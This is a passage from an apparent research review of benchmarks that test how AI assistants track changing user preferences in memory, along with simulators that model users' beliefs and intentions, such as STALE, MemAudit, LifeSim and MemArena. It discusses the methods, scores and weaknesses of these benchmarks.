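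Search has a different weakness, because it usually retrieves records that resemble the current request. A request for encouragement resembles Chen's conversation after the breakup more than her announcement that she is running for office. *PACMI* (2026) argues that in memory systems generally, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the question, so ranking by relevance does not remove it. Even finding the event conversation would not be enough, since both models had it in the 5,300-token inputs and often still chose the old preference.

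### Circumstances that make old information wrong

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of inference, mostly with facts and routines. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take the injury into account. This inference is safer than the one about Chen, because a broken leg rules out cycling whatever the person prefers.

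For each of the 400 cases, one model wrote the old statement and another wrote a later message that made it false without openly contradicting it. A model then checked that both messages were plausible and that the conflict was only implied, and human experts reviewed and edited the result. Chao and colleagues placed the two resulting conversations among unrelated chats, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the cases, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user lives in Seattle and later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In the other half, the new message concerns something else that the old statement depends on, as with the broken leg.

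STALE asks about each case in three ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary language models, with an overall score of 55.2%:

| Type of question | Example | Same attribute | Dependent attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Request with a false premise | The user cycles every day, so write a maintenance plan for the bike | 30% | 14% |
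| Ordinary request | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall, and the *STALE* code repository lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.3%.

The failure resembles the one HorizonBench found. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro could often say that the old information no longer held, yet still fail to act on this in an ordinary request. HorizonBench tests only whether a model gives the best reply, so its errors don't show whether the model would have recognized the change if asked directly.

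The false-premise scores are harder to interpret. A bike may need maintenance while its owner's leg heals, so a maintenance plan that doesn't mention the injury is not necessarily a memory failure by the model. Some of the conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The recorded conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on a trip.

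Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a memory system they ran with GPT-4o mini. On direct questions, its search found the new information 77.5% of the time, but the answer was wrong in 56.1% of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. The related old entry was among the top three it retrieved in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and on direct questions the search ranked the old one first 88.2% of the time.

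When new information arrives, their own prototype, CUPMem, classifies each related memory as still valid, outdated or uncertain. With the same GPT-4o mini, it scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for the model without a memory system. The improvement was smallest on ordinary requests, where CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of information that can change, which may not cover everything that changes in a real user's life.

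*MEME* tests whether memory systems, when one fact changes, also update the facts that depend on it. Six systems averaged 2.9% on this task, though they retrieved unchanged facts adequately. Stronger models did not close this gap, except in an agent that kept its memory in files and used Claude Opus 4.7.

### Changes that the user mentions

Models also use outdated information when the user has mentioned the change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham et al., 2026) introduced Memora, which simulates ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. A program keeps a record of each user's preferences, activities and goals, and adds, updates or deletes entries over time. The user expresses each change in conversation, and three models check that the text matches the record. Over a quarter, the average user has 1,991 conversations and 1,171 changes to their record, of which 18% are updates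 and 19% deletions.

An answer can contain the right information and still mention something outdated, so Memora's score includes a penalty:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, A is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all the facts checked that are outdated. Suppose an answer should include four current facts and leave out two outdated ones. If it includes three of the four and repeats one of the two, P is 0.75, A is 0.5 and λ is 1/3, so the score is 0.75 − 0.17, or about 0.58.

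On three months of conversations, the four language models that Uddin and colleagues tested scored between 17 and 23 out of 100 on recalling facts and between 44 and 53 on recommendations. These scores don't measure belief updating alone, because three months of conversations don't fit into the models' inputs. The models' penalty for outdated information shrank over longer periods, since the old information was often no longer in the input. The average penalty for the six dedicated memory systems grew from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over three months, out of a possible 300 for the three tasks combined.

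Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers from the best memory system for each task. Outdated information caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors, such as suggesting a historical biography to someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 errors on questions that required combining several facts. The failure in HorizonBench therefore appears in Memora mainly when the assistant makes recommendations, which is also its task in HorizonBench.

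Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In *When Memory Spans Months*, Genies, the company behind Memora, tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and two other models on one of the ten users. On three months of conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 22 to 25 on recall and 65 to 66 on recommendations, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The recommendation scores look higher than those of the older models, but one user is too few for a reliable comparison.

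In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the preferences harder to spot. Their 1,000 simulated users mostly reveal what they like while asking for something else, such as help with an email. When a preference changes, the generator places the conversation that reveals the new preference after the one that reveals the old. For instance, one user asks for vegetarian recipes and later wants high-protein meals after starting a fitness routine.

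The models tested averaged 40.1% on unchanged preferences and 35.4% on changed ones. The gap is larger than HorizonBench's, but the evidence for it is weak because the 35.4% figure has a spread of ±10.5 points. Like the original PersonaMem, the benchmark doesn't systematically include the old preference among the wrong options. As in HorizonBench, shortening the history didn't significantly help.

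Accuracy differed more between preferences that fit a stereotype of the user (48.9%) and those that went against it (33.0%). Models seem to rely partly on what people like the user usually want. This could also cause errors on HorizonBench, where a model might choose a reply for Chen because it suits a typical candidate or restaurant owner, without using her old or new preference.

Jiang and colleagues found more encouraging results for notes than HorizonBench did. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to keep a running memory of at most 2,048 tokens, and rewarded it when the memory led to a correct answer. It scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 53.8% for a version trained to read the full history of up to 32,000 tokens and 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. These scores cover all preferences, not just changed ones, but they suggest that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon might have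 lost less accuracy by taking notes if they had been trained to choose what to keep.

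## How MemAudit checks whether the simulated user disclosed the hidden state

It is fair to test an assistant on a recorded state only if the user revealed that state in conversation. According to *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), some questions in two older benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, have no factual answer anywhere in the conversation.

AMemGym avoids the problem by scripting the disclosures. *AcCoRD* (2026), which tests shopping and travel assistants, uses rules that make its simulated users reveal certain preferences only when the assistant asks. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user talk fairly freely, then uses a language model to check whether the conversation revealed the hidden state.

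### From hidden state to reconstructed state

MemAudit tests how much of a user's state someone could reconstruct from an assistant's memory. Ma and colleagues describe this as a chain:

hidden state u → disclosed evidence e → stored memory m → reconstructed state û

One simulated user is a driver who knows the roads around Batavia, New York. He asks an assistant to help him put several stops in a sensible order. The assistant's memory system stores something about the conversation, and later another language model, the *reader*, uses that memory to describe his knowledge of geography.

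Each step can lose information. The driver may get his answer without mentioning a road. The memory system may record only that he likes short replies. Or it may store a good note about his routes that its search fails to find, or that the reader misinterprets.

### The users and their tasks

MemAudit has 50 simulated users, all living in the United States. Their profiles come from *DeepPersona* (2025), a generator that builds detailed fictional people from a large taxonomy of human attributes. For each user, a model picks 31 dimensions from a fixed list and describes the user's value on each in at most 15 words, which gives 1,550 targets.

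| Category | Targets per user | Source of the dimensions | Example of a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 7 | O*NET, a US government database of occupations | Troubleshoots household failures |
| Knowledge | 7 | O*NET | Has a working sense of local roads |
| Past events | 7 | Research on autobiographical memory and life stories | Realized that asking questions beats pretending to understand |
| Self-image | 5 | HEXACO, a model of personality with six broad factors | Quietly fair and by-the-book |
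| Assistance preferences | 5 | Styles of interaction, such as level of detail | Wants firm correction when something is off |

The dimensions come from these sources, but a language model invents the values, and Ma and colleagues don't present them as measurements of real personalities. The model also picks only dimensions on which the user has a distinctive position, so Ma and colleagues regard their scores as upper bounds on what randomly selected dimensions would give.

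A model then writes one task for each dimension, as an opening message asking for ordinary help. The message should lead the user towards the target without naming it. For example, the user might ask how to handle a problem "bigger than a simple fix" when the target is how they deal with problems they can't easily fix. A request to "keep better track of service calls" would be a bad test of precise record-keeping because it already describes the trait.

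Another model, the critic, reads the task and its category, but not the user's profile or the target, and guesses what the message implies about its sender. If the wording reveals the trait, an editor model rewrites the task.

The critic checks only the opening message. In later turns, the user simulator's prompt contains the whole hidden state and an instruction to volunteer past events that resemble the current situation.

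### The recovery score

The assistant works through a user's 31 tasks in separate conversations, and its memory carries over between them. The reader then describes each dimension in at most 15 words, or answers "unknown". A judge model compares the description with the recorded value and scores the description 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Ma and colleagues average these scores within each category and then average the five results. Suppose a user's five assistance preferences score 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, an average of 0.80. If the averages for skills, knowledge, past events and self-image are 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.60, the recovery score is

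(0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.58

A plain average over all 31 targets would be 0.56. The two-step average gives each category the same weight, so a single preference affects the score more than a single past event does.

The reader tries to reconstruct every target twice, first from the whole memory store and then from the five items the system's own search ranks highest. If it succeeds with the whole store but fails with the five items, the information was in memory but the search did not find it.

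| Memory system | What it stores | Whole store | Top five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.000 | – |
| Verbatim | Every turn, word for word | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes written by a model | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | Several kinds of notes, managed by a trained model | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Mem-T's whole-store score is not comparable with the others, because its store was usually too long for the reader to process.

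The assistants completed at least 99.87% of the tasks with every system, including the one without memory. Six of the 7,750 conversations failed, all because they reached the 25-turn limit. The high success rate was almost guaranteed because each task is a request that a new user could plausibly make, and the user supplies any missing details. Success on such tasks therefore does not measure memory.

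The verbatim system is the most informative comparison because it loses nothing in storage, yet the reader scored only 0.624 with it. The two systems that rewrite conversations into notes did almost as well. Storage can still lose particular facts. For one user who sees himself as fair, the reader scored 0.75 with A-Mem's notes but answered "unknown" with Mem0's. On average, though, most of the missing 0.38 must come from what the user didn't disclose, how well the reader interpreted the conversations, or how the judge graded its answers. Ma and colleagues tried other judges but not other readers, so a stronger reader than GPT-5.4 mini might recover considerably more.

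#### What the search finds

Searching caused a further loss. When the reader had A-Mem's whole store, it recognized that the driver knew the Batavia area. But when A-Mem searched for his "geographic_knowledge", the top results included remarks about how he liked his messages worded, and the reader answered "unknown". His messages about stops and routes apparently did not resemble the abstract query closely enough.

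MemAudit's search may be too easy for preferences, which scored 0.72 to 0.74 even with five items. The query names the preference it should find, but a working assistant usually has only the user's latest request. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) used the user's messages as queries in its benchmark, MemPABench. With three search-based memory systems, an applicable preference reached the assistant in only 7 of 334 cases. In the two cases traced in detail, every system had stored the preference.

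The score of zero without memory is also a poor baseline, because the reader had to answer "unknown" instead of guessing. Many of the users Ma and colleagues quote, students and drivers alike, want plain, specific replies without filler, so a reader that guessed this for everyone would probably earn some credit. Scoring each description against a different user's recorded value would show how much.

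### Dividing up the low scores

When a target scores below 0.75, Ma and colleagues use up to three further checks to find out why:

- From the task and the recorded value alone, a model decides whether the task could ever lead the user to reveal the target. If not, the task is at fault.
- If it could, a model reads the conversation and decides whether the user revealed enough for a competent memory system to infer the value. If so, the label is "memory failure".
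- If the user didn't reveal enough, a model decides whether the assistant never came near the topic or the simulated user said too little about it.

The table shows the results for the whole stores of the three systems that the reader could process in full.

| Outcome | Verbatim | A-Mem | Mem0 | Share of all low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered (0.75 or higher) | 982 | 950 | 961 | – |
| Task could not invite the fact | 43 | 45 | 44 | 7.5% |
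| Assistant never raised the topic | 41 | 51 | 46 | 7.9% |
| Simulated user withheld the fact | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Memory failure | 481 | 500 | 494 | 83.9% |

The label "memory failure" covers anything that went wrong after the user disclosed the fact, including mistakes by the reader and the judge. The name is misleading, because the verbatim system kept every word and still has 481 of these failures. The assistant also isn't always to blame for failing to raise a topic. An assistant helping a student with a worksheet has no obvious reason to ask about turning points in the student's life.

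#### How often the user disclosed the fact

The run without memory measures disclosure most directly because it recovers no targets, so all 1,550 go through the checks. The model classified 1,410 of them (91%) as disclosed by the user. The next table compares these rates with the verbatim system's results. Its last column excludes targets whose failures the checks attributed to the task, the assistant or the user.

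| Category | Disclosed, in the run without memory | Recovery score, verbatim whole store | Disclosed targets recovered from that store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 99% | 0.645 | 70% |
| Knowledge | 98% | 0.657 | 69% |
| Past events | 81% | 0.451 | 37% |
| Self-image | 78% | 0.609 | 74% |
| Assistance preferences | 98% | 0.759 | 91% |

Past events were the hardest category for every system to recover. Users' frequent failure to mention them can't be the main reason, because users disclosed their self-image even less often and the reader recovered it much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that an event is hard to recover because the target includes what the event meant to the user, which a memory system may not connect with what happened.

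Ma and colleagues' own example raises some doubt about this. A student read a story about a girl who moved to California and realized that asking questions is better than pretending to understand. In the conversation that is supposed to reveal this realization, the student asks for help with a worksheet and likes the assistant's suggestion to think "I don't have to know it yet." Ma and colleagues count this as disclosure, but the messages they quote mention neither the story nor asking questions, and a careful reader could easily miss the connection.

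The model that checks for disclosure may be too lenient because it sees the recorded value while it reads, as AMemGym's experts did. HorizonBench's annotators had to infer the new value themselves.

Ma and colleagues had people relabel 120 low scores, and the people agreed with the automatic label in 75% of cases. On whether the user had disclosed the fact, they agreed in 71 of 86 applicable cases (kappa 0.61). People confirmed disclosure in 22 of the 28 applicable cases labeled as memory failures. After correcting for this, the estimated share of targets that users disclosed or the reader recovered falls from about 94% to 87%, though the correction is rough because it relies on only 28 cases.

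Stronger models also attributed more of the same low scores to assistants that never raised the topic. The share was 9% for GPT-5.4 mini and about 25% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The share attributed to memory failures was 83% for GPT-5.4 mini, 71% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues combine the two causes and report that all three models attribute more than 91% of failures to the assistant or its memory. But the two causes need to stay separate when judging whether the recorded answers are fair, because a memory system can't store a fact that the assistant never drew out.

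Some of the counts are hard to reconcile even with a single judge. For Mem-T's whole store, the checks attributed 65 of 1,353 low scores to the assistant or the user. For its top five items, they attributed 160 of only 926. Ma and colleagues explain such increases by noting that targets recovered from the whole store can fail with five items and be checked for the first time. But to account for the 95 additional cases, nearly half of the 197 targets the reader recovered from Mem-T's whole store would have to be new failures without disclosure. It seems more likely that the judge's verdicts varied between runs.

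#### Testing the cause directly

An evaluator can also locate a failure by repairing one step and seeing whether the answer improves. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) first replaces a system's search with a perfect one, then its stored notes with the relevant passages from the history. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the model the right passage and, if the model still fails, states the preference outright. *MemDoctor* (2026) argues more generally that counting failures by stage shows where they appear, but finding their effects requires intervening.

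The equivalent in MemAudit would be to give the reader only the conversation written for a target, without the recorded value. If the reader then succeeded, the user must have disclosed enough, and the earlier failure came from storage, search or the length of the store. If strong models and people all failed, the target was probably unfair.

### Model judges and fixed states

The recovery scores also depend on a model's judgment. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the whole-store scores of the three comparable systems fell by about 0.04. The best system stayed the same for both the whole store and the top five items, and the order changed only between systems that were already within 0.03 of each other.

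Individual scores are less dependable. For a user who wants firm correction, one description began with "high pushback tolerance" and scored 0, while another began with "low pushback tolerance" and scored 0.75. Both then mentioned tighter revisions or corrections. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the dimension's wording, since tolerance of pushback can mean several things.

MemAudit also keeps each user's hidden state fixed through all 31 conversations, so it can't test whether a memory system would replace Mei Ling Chen's love of stories with a later preference for action plans, or keep both and retrieve the wrong one.

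MemPABench checks disclosure in a setting where users' preferences change. Its four users, modeled on renamed television characters, each have 99 sessions with an assistant over four months. They reveal how they want the assistant to behave only through their reactions, and two annotators found that these reactions conveyed the preference in 99.3% of a sample. Five of each user's preferences change after the assistant does something that has an unwelcome result. In 25% of cases, the assistant made the right choice both before and after a change when it used the best memory system, a file of notes that it reads in full. It did so in 11% of cases without memory and in 98% when the prompt stated the current preference.

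## How LifeSim and related systems simulate a user's beliefs, intentions and surroundings

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) derives each request from the simulated user's surroundings, recent events and personality. This reflects how real users' reasons for asking depend on their day. The same person may want different things from an assistant in a gym at noon and in bed at midnight. MemAudit's users, by contrast, ask for help because a model has written them a task.

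### Beliefs, desires and intentions

LifeSim follows the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s to explain how people plan. A belief is what a person takes to be true, a desire is something they would like, and an intention is something they have committed to doing. For example, Mei Ling Chen believes her debate is in the morning. She would like to rehearse, feel more confident and get some sleep, but she can't do everything at once. Once she intends to ask the assistant for encouragement, she stops considering options that would get in the way, such as going straight to bed. If she believed the debate had been postponed, the same desires would probably lead to a different intention.

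This distinction helps explain why a user changes. A user who stops asking for stories may have learned something new, started to want something else, or chosen differently between two things they already wanted.

LifeSim uses the term "belief" loosely. Its "long-term belief" is the user's whole profile, including preferences. Its "short-term belief" is a language model's guesses about what might be happening to the user. The user doesn't necessarily believe these guesses, so LifeSim has no clear way to represent a user who is mistaken.

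### A lunchtime at the gym

One LifeSim user is a man aged 18 to 35 who is patient and goal-oriented and likes evidence-based advice. His episode takes place at a gym at 12:26 on Monday, May 7, 2012, after a rainy morning.

The simulated user's times and places come from Foursquare, an app on which people recorded where they were. Duan and colleagues used a year of check-ins from New York and Tokyo, 3,374 sequences in all, and added weather records. A model describes the kind of person who might have made each sequence, and the program gives the simulated user the sequence whose description best matches the user's profile.

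LifeSim then decides whether anything happens at the gym that would make him want an assistant. The probability is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ΔT))

where ΔT is the time since the last such event. The published algorithm counts ΔT in steps along the route, so the probability is 73% at the first stop after an event and 88% at the second. Users would then need an assistant at about three-quarters of the places they visit, which seems like a lot.

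If an event occurs, a model writes three hypotheses about it: one physical, one psychological and one about the surroundings. For the man at the gym, these might be that he has a cramp, that he is unhappy about his weight and that the treadmill is broken (these examples are invented).

The desires come from a pool of about 113,000 pairs, each consisting of a request and a situation that might lead to it. The requests are from real conversations with chatbots, but a model invented the situations. For each hypothesis, the program retrieves the three pairs with the most similar situations, which gives nine candidates. A model discards the impossible ones and ranks the rest by likelihood. The program then draws one with probability

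P(Iᵢ) = exp(−rᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−rₖ)

where rᵢ is the candidate's rank. If all nine remain, it draws the first with probability 63%, the second with 23% and the third with 9%. The user therefore tends to do the most predictable thing, but not always. The chosen desire becomes the user's intention, and a model adjusts the request and its situation to fit the place, the weather and earlier events.

In this episode, the man has weighed himself at home, disliked the result and decided he needs a better way to burn fat. He would prefer low-impact exercise other than running, such as swimming, but he doesn't mention this at first.

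The simulator then turns the intention into a conversation. Before each message, it checks whether the assistant is repeating itself, predicts the user's emotion and decides whether to continue. The man asks how to burn fat, and the assistant recommends strength training and high-intensity intervals. After two more questions, he complains that the advice is generic and that he doesn't want to run or do high-impact workouts. The assistant tells him to adjust the intensity but never asks what kind of exercise he likes.

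### Scoring what the user did not ask for

LifeSim-Eval, the benchmark built on this simulator, has 120 users with ten episodes each. The 1,200 scenarios cover eight domains: exercise, diet, mental health, childcare, elderly care, education, travel and leisure.

For each scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 lists what a good response should cover, and human experts keep the items the user would care about. The model labels an item *explicit* if the user would ask for it directly and *implicit* if the assistant has to infer it, and annotators check the labels. Each checklist has at most five items.

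Before every reply, the tested assistant states what it thinks the user wants. Its *recognition* score is the share of the checklist that these guesses cover, and its *completion* score is the share that its replies satisfy. Both scores are averaged over three model judges.

| Model | Explicit, recognized | Implicit, recognized | Explicit, completed | Implicit, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 80.6 | 59.3 | 75.8 | 58.2 |
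| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 73.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 52.2 | 76.9 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 73.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.8 | 35.8 | 57.0 | 30.0 |

All 14 models scored more than 20 points higher at recognizing explicit intentions than implicit ones. For most of them, completing an implicit intention was only slightly harder than recognizing it, so the main difficulty with implicit intentions was apparently working out what the user needed rather than acting on it.

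The two DeepSeek models' lead on implicit intentions may be partly an artifact, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the scenarios and the first draft of each checklist. Explicit and implicit intentions are also sometimes hard to tell apart. In one scenario, a jogger twists an ankle on gravel. Advice on running more safely on uneven ground counts as explicit, and advice on preventing similar injuries counts as implicit, although much the same answer would cover both. The labeling prompt requires at least two intentions of each kind whenever there are four or more, so users get implicit needs whether or not the situation suggests any.

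Asking questions did not clearly help assistants complete users' implicit intentions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended 51% of its replies with a question and GPT-5 only 17%, yet GPT-5 completed slightly more of these intentions. Questions might help more with real users, since LifeSim instructs its simulated users to avoid revealing personal information or mentioning specific life events directly.

Duan and colleagues also tested assistants on histories of up to ten episodes, with more than 14,000 tokens of conversation. The user revealed a preference in the first episode, and the test came in the last. As the history grew, completion of explicit intentions stayed about the same, but completion of implicit ones declined. Long-term preferences never change in LifeSim-Eval, so, like MemAudit, it can't test whether a model notices a change.

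#### Checks against people

Three annotators rated the simulated users in 30 scenarios on naturalness and on fit with the intention, profile and context, and the average scores were above 91 out of 100. Two experts judged more than 95% of the intentions in 50 scenarios reasonable. On 150 simulations, the model judges' scores agreed well with those of three annotators (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). These checks show that the episodes are plausible, but they don't show that a real person would make the same requests, since many different requests would be plausible for, say, a man in a gym.

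The timing of LifeSim's events matches Foursquare data much better than that of a simulator without location data. This comparison with real behavior is weaker than it looks, because LifeSim takes its times from Foursquare. Check-ins also record when people went somewhere, not when they wanted help from an assistant.

GPT-4o gave the event sequences 97 out of 100 for fit with the user's profile, but a published example has obvious faults. The profile describes a young woman with little motivation to support others, while the events describe a middle-aged married man who asks for encouraging messages to send to a discouraged teammate. In another event, the model has the user buy a sandwich at the location "Subway", which probably meant a station.

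### A logged world of many people

Other people appear in LifeSim only as details in a user's events. *MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulates 50 people who talk to one another as well as to their assistants. Its simulator, MASIM, logs 13,343 conversations over 15 days. Each person has a personality, close and distant contacts, and a memory of what they have heard. Each event has a list of people who know about it. For example, everyone hears about a public holiday, but when two people have dinner together, only they know about it.

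Zhang and Ma use the example of Alice's medical appointment, which Charlie's assistant learns about through other people. The sequence below is an invented version of that example.

| Day | What the log records | What Charlie has heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice tells Bob that her appointment is on Tuesday | Nothing |
| 3 | Bob tells Charlie | Tuesday, from Bob |
| 5 | Alice tells Dana that the appointment has moved to Friday | Tuesday, from Bob |
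| 7 | Alice tells Charlie about the move | Friday, from Alice |

On day 6, the best answer Charlie's assistant can give is "Tuesday, according to Bob", although the appointment is on Friday. An answer key that recorded only the true date would mark this wrong. MASIM avoids the problem by filtering the log for each person, keeping only the conversations that person took part in and the events they could know about. An evaluator can then look up whether a fact reached the assistant, whereas MemAudit used a model to judge this. Bob's idea that the appointment is on Tuesday is also a belief in Bratman's sense, because it can be false.

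The log can also be used to answer questions about who first told Charlie, whether two people gave different versions, and whether Alice wanted the information kept private. Answers for five of MemArena's six question types come from the log. For the sixth type, factual questions, a model writes the questions and answers from the text, and the program saves which conversation they came from. The filtering is not perfect. In one check, the recorded evidence was in the person's own history for 96.3% of the questions.

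Qwen3-32B correctly answered only 54% of the questions that require connecting several conversations, even when it received exactly the right conversations. When the conversations had to be found by search, no combination of the five models and the search methods Zhang and Ma tried got above 13%. Part of the difficulty is that the conversations share one world, so the same people keep coming up. When Zhang and Ma renamed the people in the irrelevant conversations and changed nothing else, the share of the right conversations that appeared in the top ten search results rose by 15 percentage points. Benchmarks that hide the evidence among unrelated chats, as PrefEval and STALE do, may therefore make the search too easy.

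News spreads slowly in MASIM because all of a day's conversations start from what people knew that morning. Someone who hears something at breakfast can't repeat it at lunch. MASIM also covers only fifteen days, compared with HorizonBench's six months, and its questions are about facts and permissions rather than changing preferences.

### Whether a written state keeps a user in character

A simulator can keep a written record of the user's state or rely on the persona and the conversation so far. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its simulator rewrites a document about the user before every message. Values and long-term goals change slowly in this document, while mood and current concerns change quickly. An assistant that can see the document writes the replies, which then serve as training examples for models that can't see it.

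The pilot study used 20 personas. The version without a written state used the same language model and personas, but it also lacked the instructions that vary how the user behaves, for example by asking for a summary or correcting the assistant. A model judge scored how specific the user's messages were to the persona (*persona specificity*) from 1 to 5.

| Version | Score at the start | Score at turn 20 |
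|---|---|---|
| Neither written state nor behavior instructions | 3.31 | 3.20 |
| Behavior instructions only | 3.35 | 3.28 |
| Written state only | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| Both | 3.32 | 3.40 |

By turn 20, the full version scored 0.2 points higher on the five-point scale than the version with neither the written state nor the behavior instructions. Because the scores varied little, this small difference gives a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) of 0.66. Most of the difference seems to come from the written state, which added 0.12 to 0.15 points, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the behavior instructions.

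The full version also explored topics in more depth. Its advantage was small over the first five turns (d = 0.16), largest over the first 30 (d = 1.22) and still large over all 40 (d = 1.02).

These results suggest that a written state helps a simulated user stay focused, but it is less clear whether it keeps the user consistent. A user who mentions their restaurant in every message is specific even if the details contradict each other. The benefit was largest for the user's goals (d = 1.03) and close to zero for identity and communication style, perhaps because the persona already covered those in both versions.

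The comparison has other weaknesses. Without the written state or behavior instructions, users wrote messages 2.4 times as long, which could have affected the judge. In the full version, the assistant sees the user's state, so its replies may have drawn out more specific messages. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini throughout and did not have people judge the pilot. People approved 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations from the finished dataset, but did not compare them with conversations from a simpler simulator. Forty turns are very few compared with a HorizonBench history.

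LifeSim makes a similar comparison with human ratings. When Duan and colleagues removed the step that keeps track of the assistant's earlier advice, the model judge's score for consistency with the persona fell from 96 to 86, while the human score fell only from 95.3 to 94.4. People rated just 30 scenarios, so they may have missed a real difference, but it can't have been very obvious.

#### Repeating the persona

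A written state may help partly because rewriting it repeats the user's details close to the next message. Simple reminders reduced drift in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Model judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Periodically repeating the full persona reduced the drift rate by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%.

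Telling the model which behaviors had drifted worked much better, reducing drift by 87%. But this instruction came from a monitor that received the judges' ratings on the same 18 items used for the final score, so some of the reduction may come from steering the model toward those items. No method stopped the drift entirely. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that simply repeated the persona, so we can't tell from their pilot how much *updating* the state contributes.

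A simulator can also keep an accurate record of a user's state while the user's messages stop reflecting it. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character described it consistently throughout a conversation, but strong and moderate traits became less visible in what the character said. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the model fixed questions about its persona outside the dialogue, so it could miss drift in the messages themselves. An accurate state document likewise does not by itself show that the conversation expresses the state.

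### What a richer state costs

The episode at the gym combines several kinds of data:

| Part of the episode | Source |
|---|---|
| Time and place | A real person's Foursquare check-ins |
| Weather | Weather records |
| Profile | A dataset of Twitter users, plus personality traits and preferences from another dataset |
| Request | Real chatbot conversations, reworded by a model |
| Reason for the request, and the user's emotions | A language model |

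Researchers could check most of these parts separately, for instance by comparing how often simulated and real users ask about exercise. But the parts come from different people, and no one in the data has this profile, visited this gym and then asked this question. The language model connected the profile, the visit and the question. A test of implicit intentions depends on those connections, because the assistant has to infer what this man wants from his situation. HorizonBench has the same problem with its links between life events and preferences.

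Each added part can also contradict the rest, as with the young woman who became a middle-aged man. If a user's state had ten parts and each fit the rest 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of users would have at least one contradiction.

Wang and colleagues describe the entries in their invented state as control variables for the simulator, not measurements of anyone's mind. Such a state may still be useful for training. Qwen2.5-7B's score on PrefEval's test of writing replies that respect a preference rose from 23.4% to 56.8% after they trained it on their data. They did not, for comparison, train a model on replies from an assistant that couldn't see the state, so it is unclear how much the state helped.

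Another option is to simulate a part of the state that people can report directly. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that evaluate the assistant's latest reply before writing the user's next message. The evaluation includes a rating, which training aims to match to real people's ratings. Such ratings could show whether a simulated Chen likes a story as much as real users in her position do, but not whether a campaign for city council would make those users want a plan instead of a story.

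## How simulated users differ from real ones

People who read simulated conversations one at a time often find them convincing. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators read 64 transcripts, 16 from real users and 48 from three versions of a simulator, and said whether each user was a person or an AI. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance. They judged 72% of the best version's users to be people, compared with 75% of the real users.

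Sixteen transcripts per version is very few, and a set of conversations can be unrealistic even if each one is believable. Only some real users thank the assistant, so a thousand simulated users who all do so would be unrealistic, even though any one of them would look normal. Three studies from 2026 therefore compared large sets of simulated and real conversations to measure the difference between them, called the *realism gap*.

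### Longer messages and more disclosure

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,000 real dialogues in WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. In each dialogue, a user works on a single task for at least four turns, and the tasks cover 16 domains, from nutrition to job applications. A model summarized each task in a few words, such as writing a resume for an accounts assistant. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o mini as the assistant.

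Six of the seven simulators were made by prompting GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 to play two personas each. The generic persona was "a human user", and the informed persona was a person invented to suit the task, such as an adult who has just learned they have type 2 diabetes. The seventh simulator, UserLM, is a small model that other researchers trained on the user turns in WildChat.

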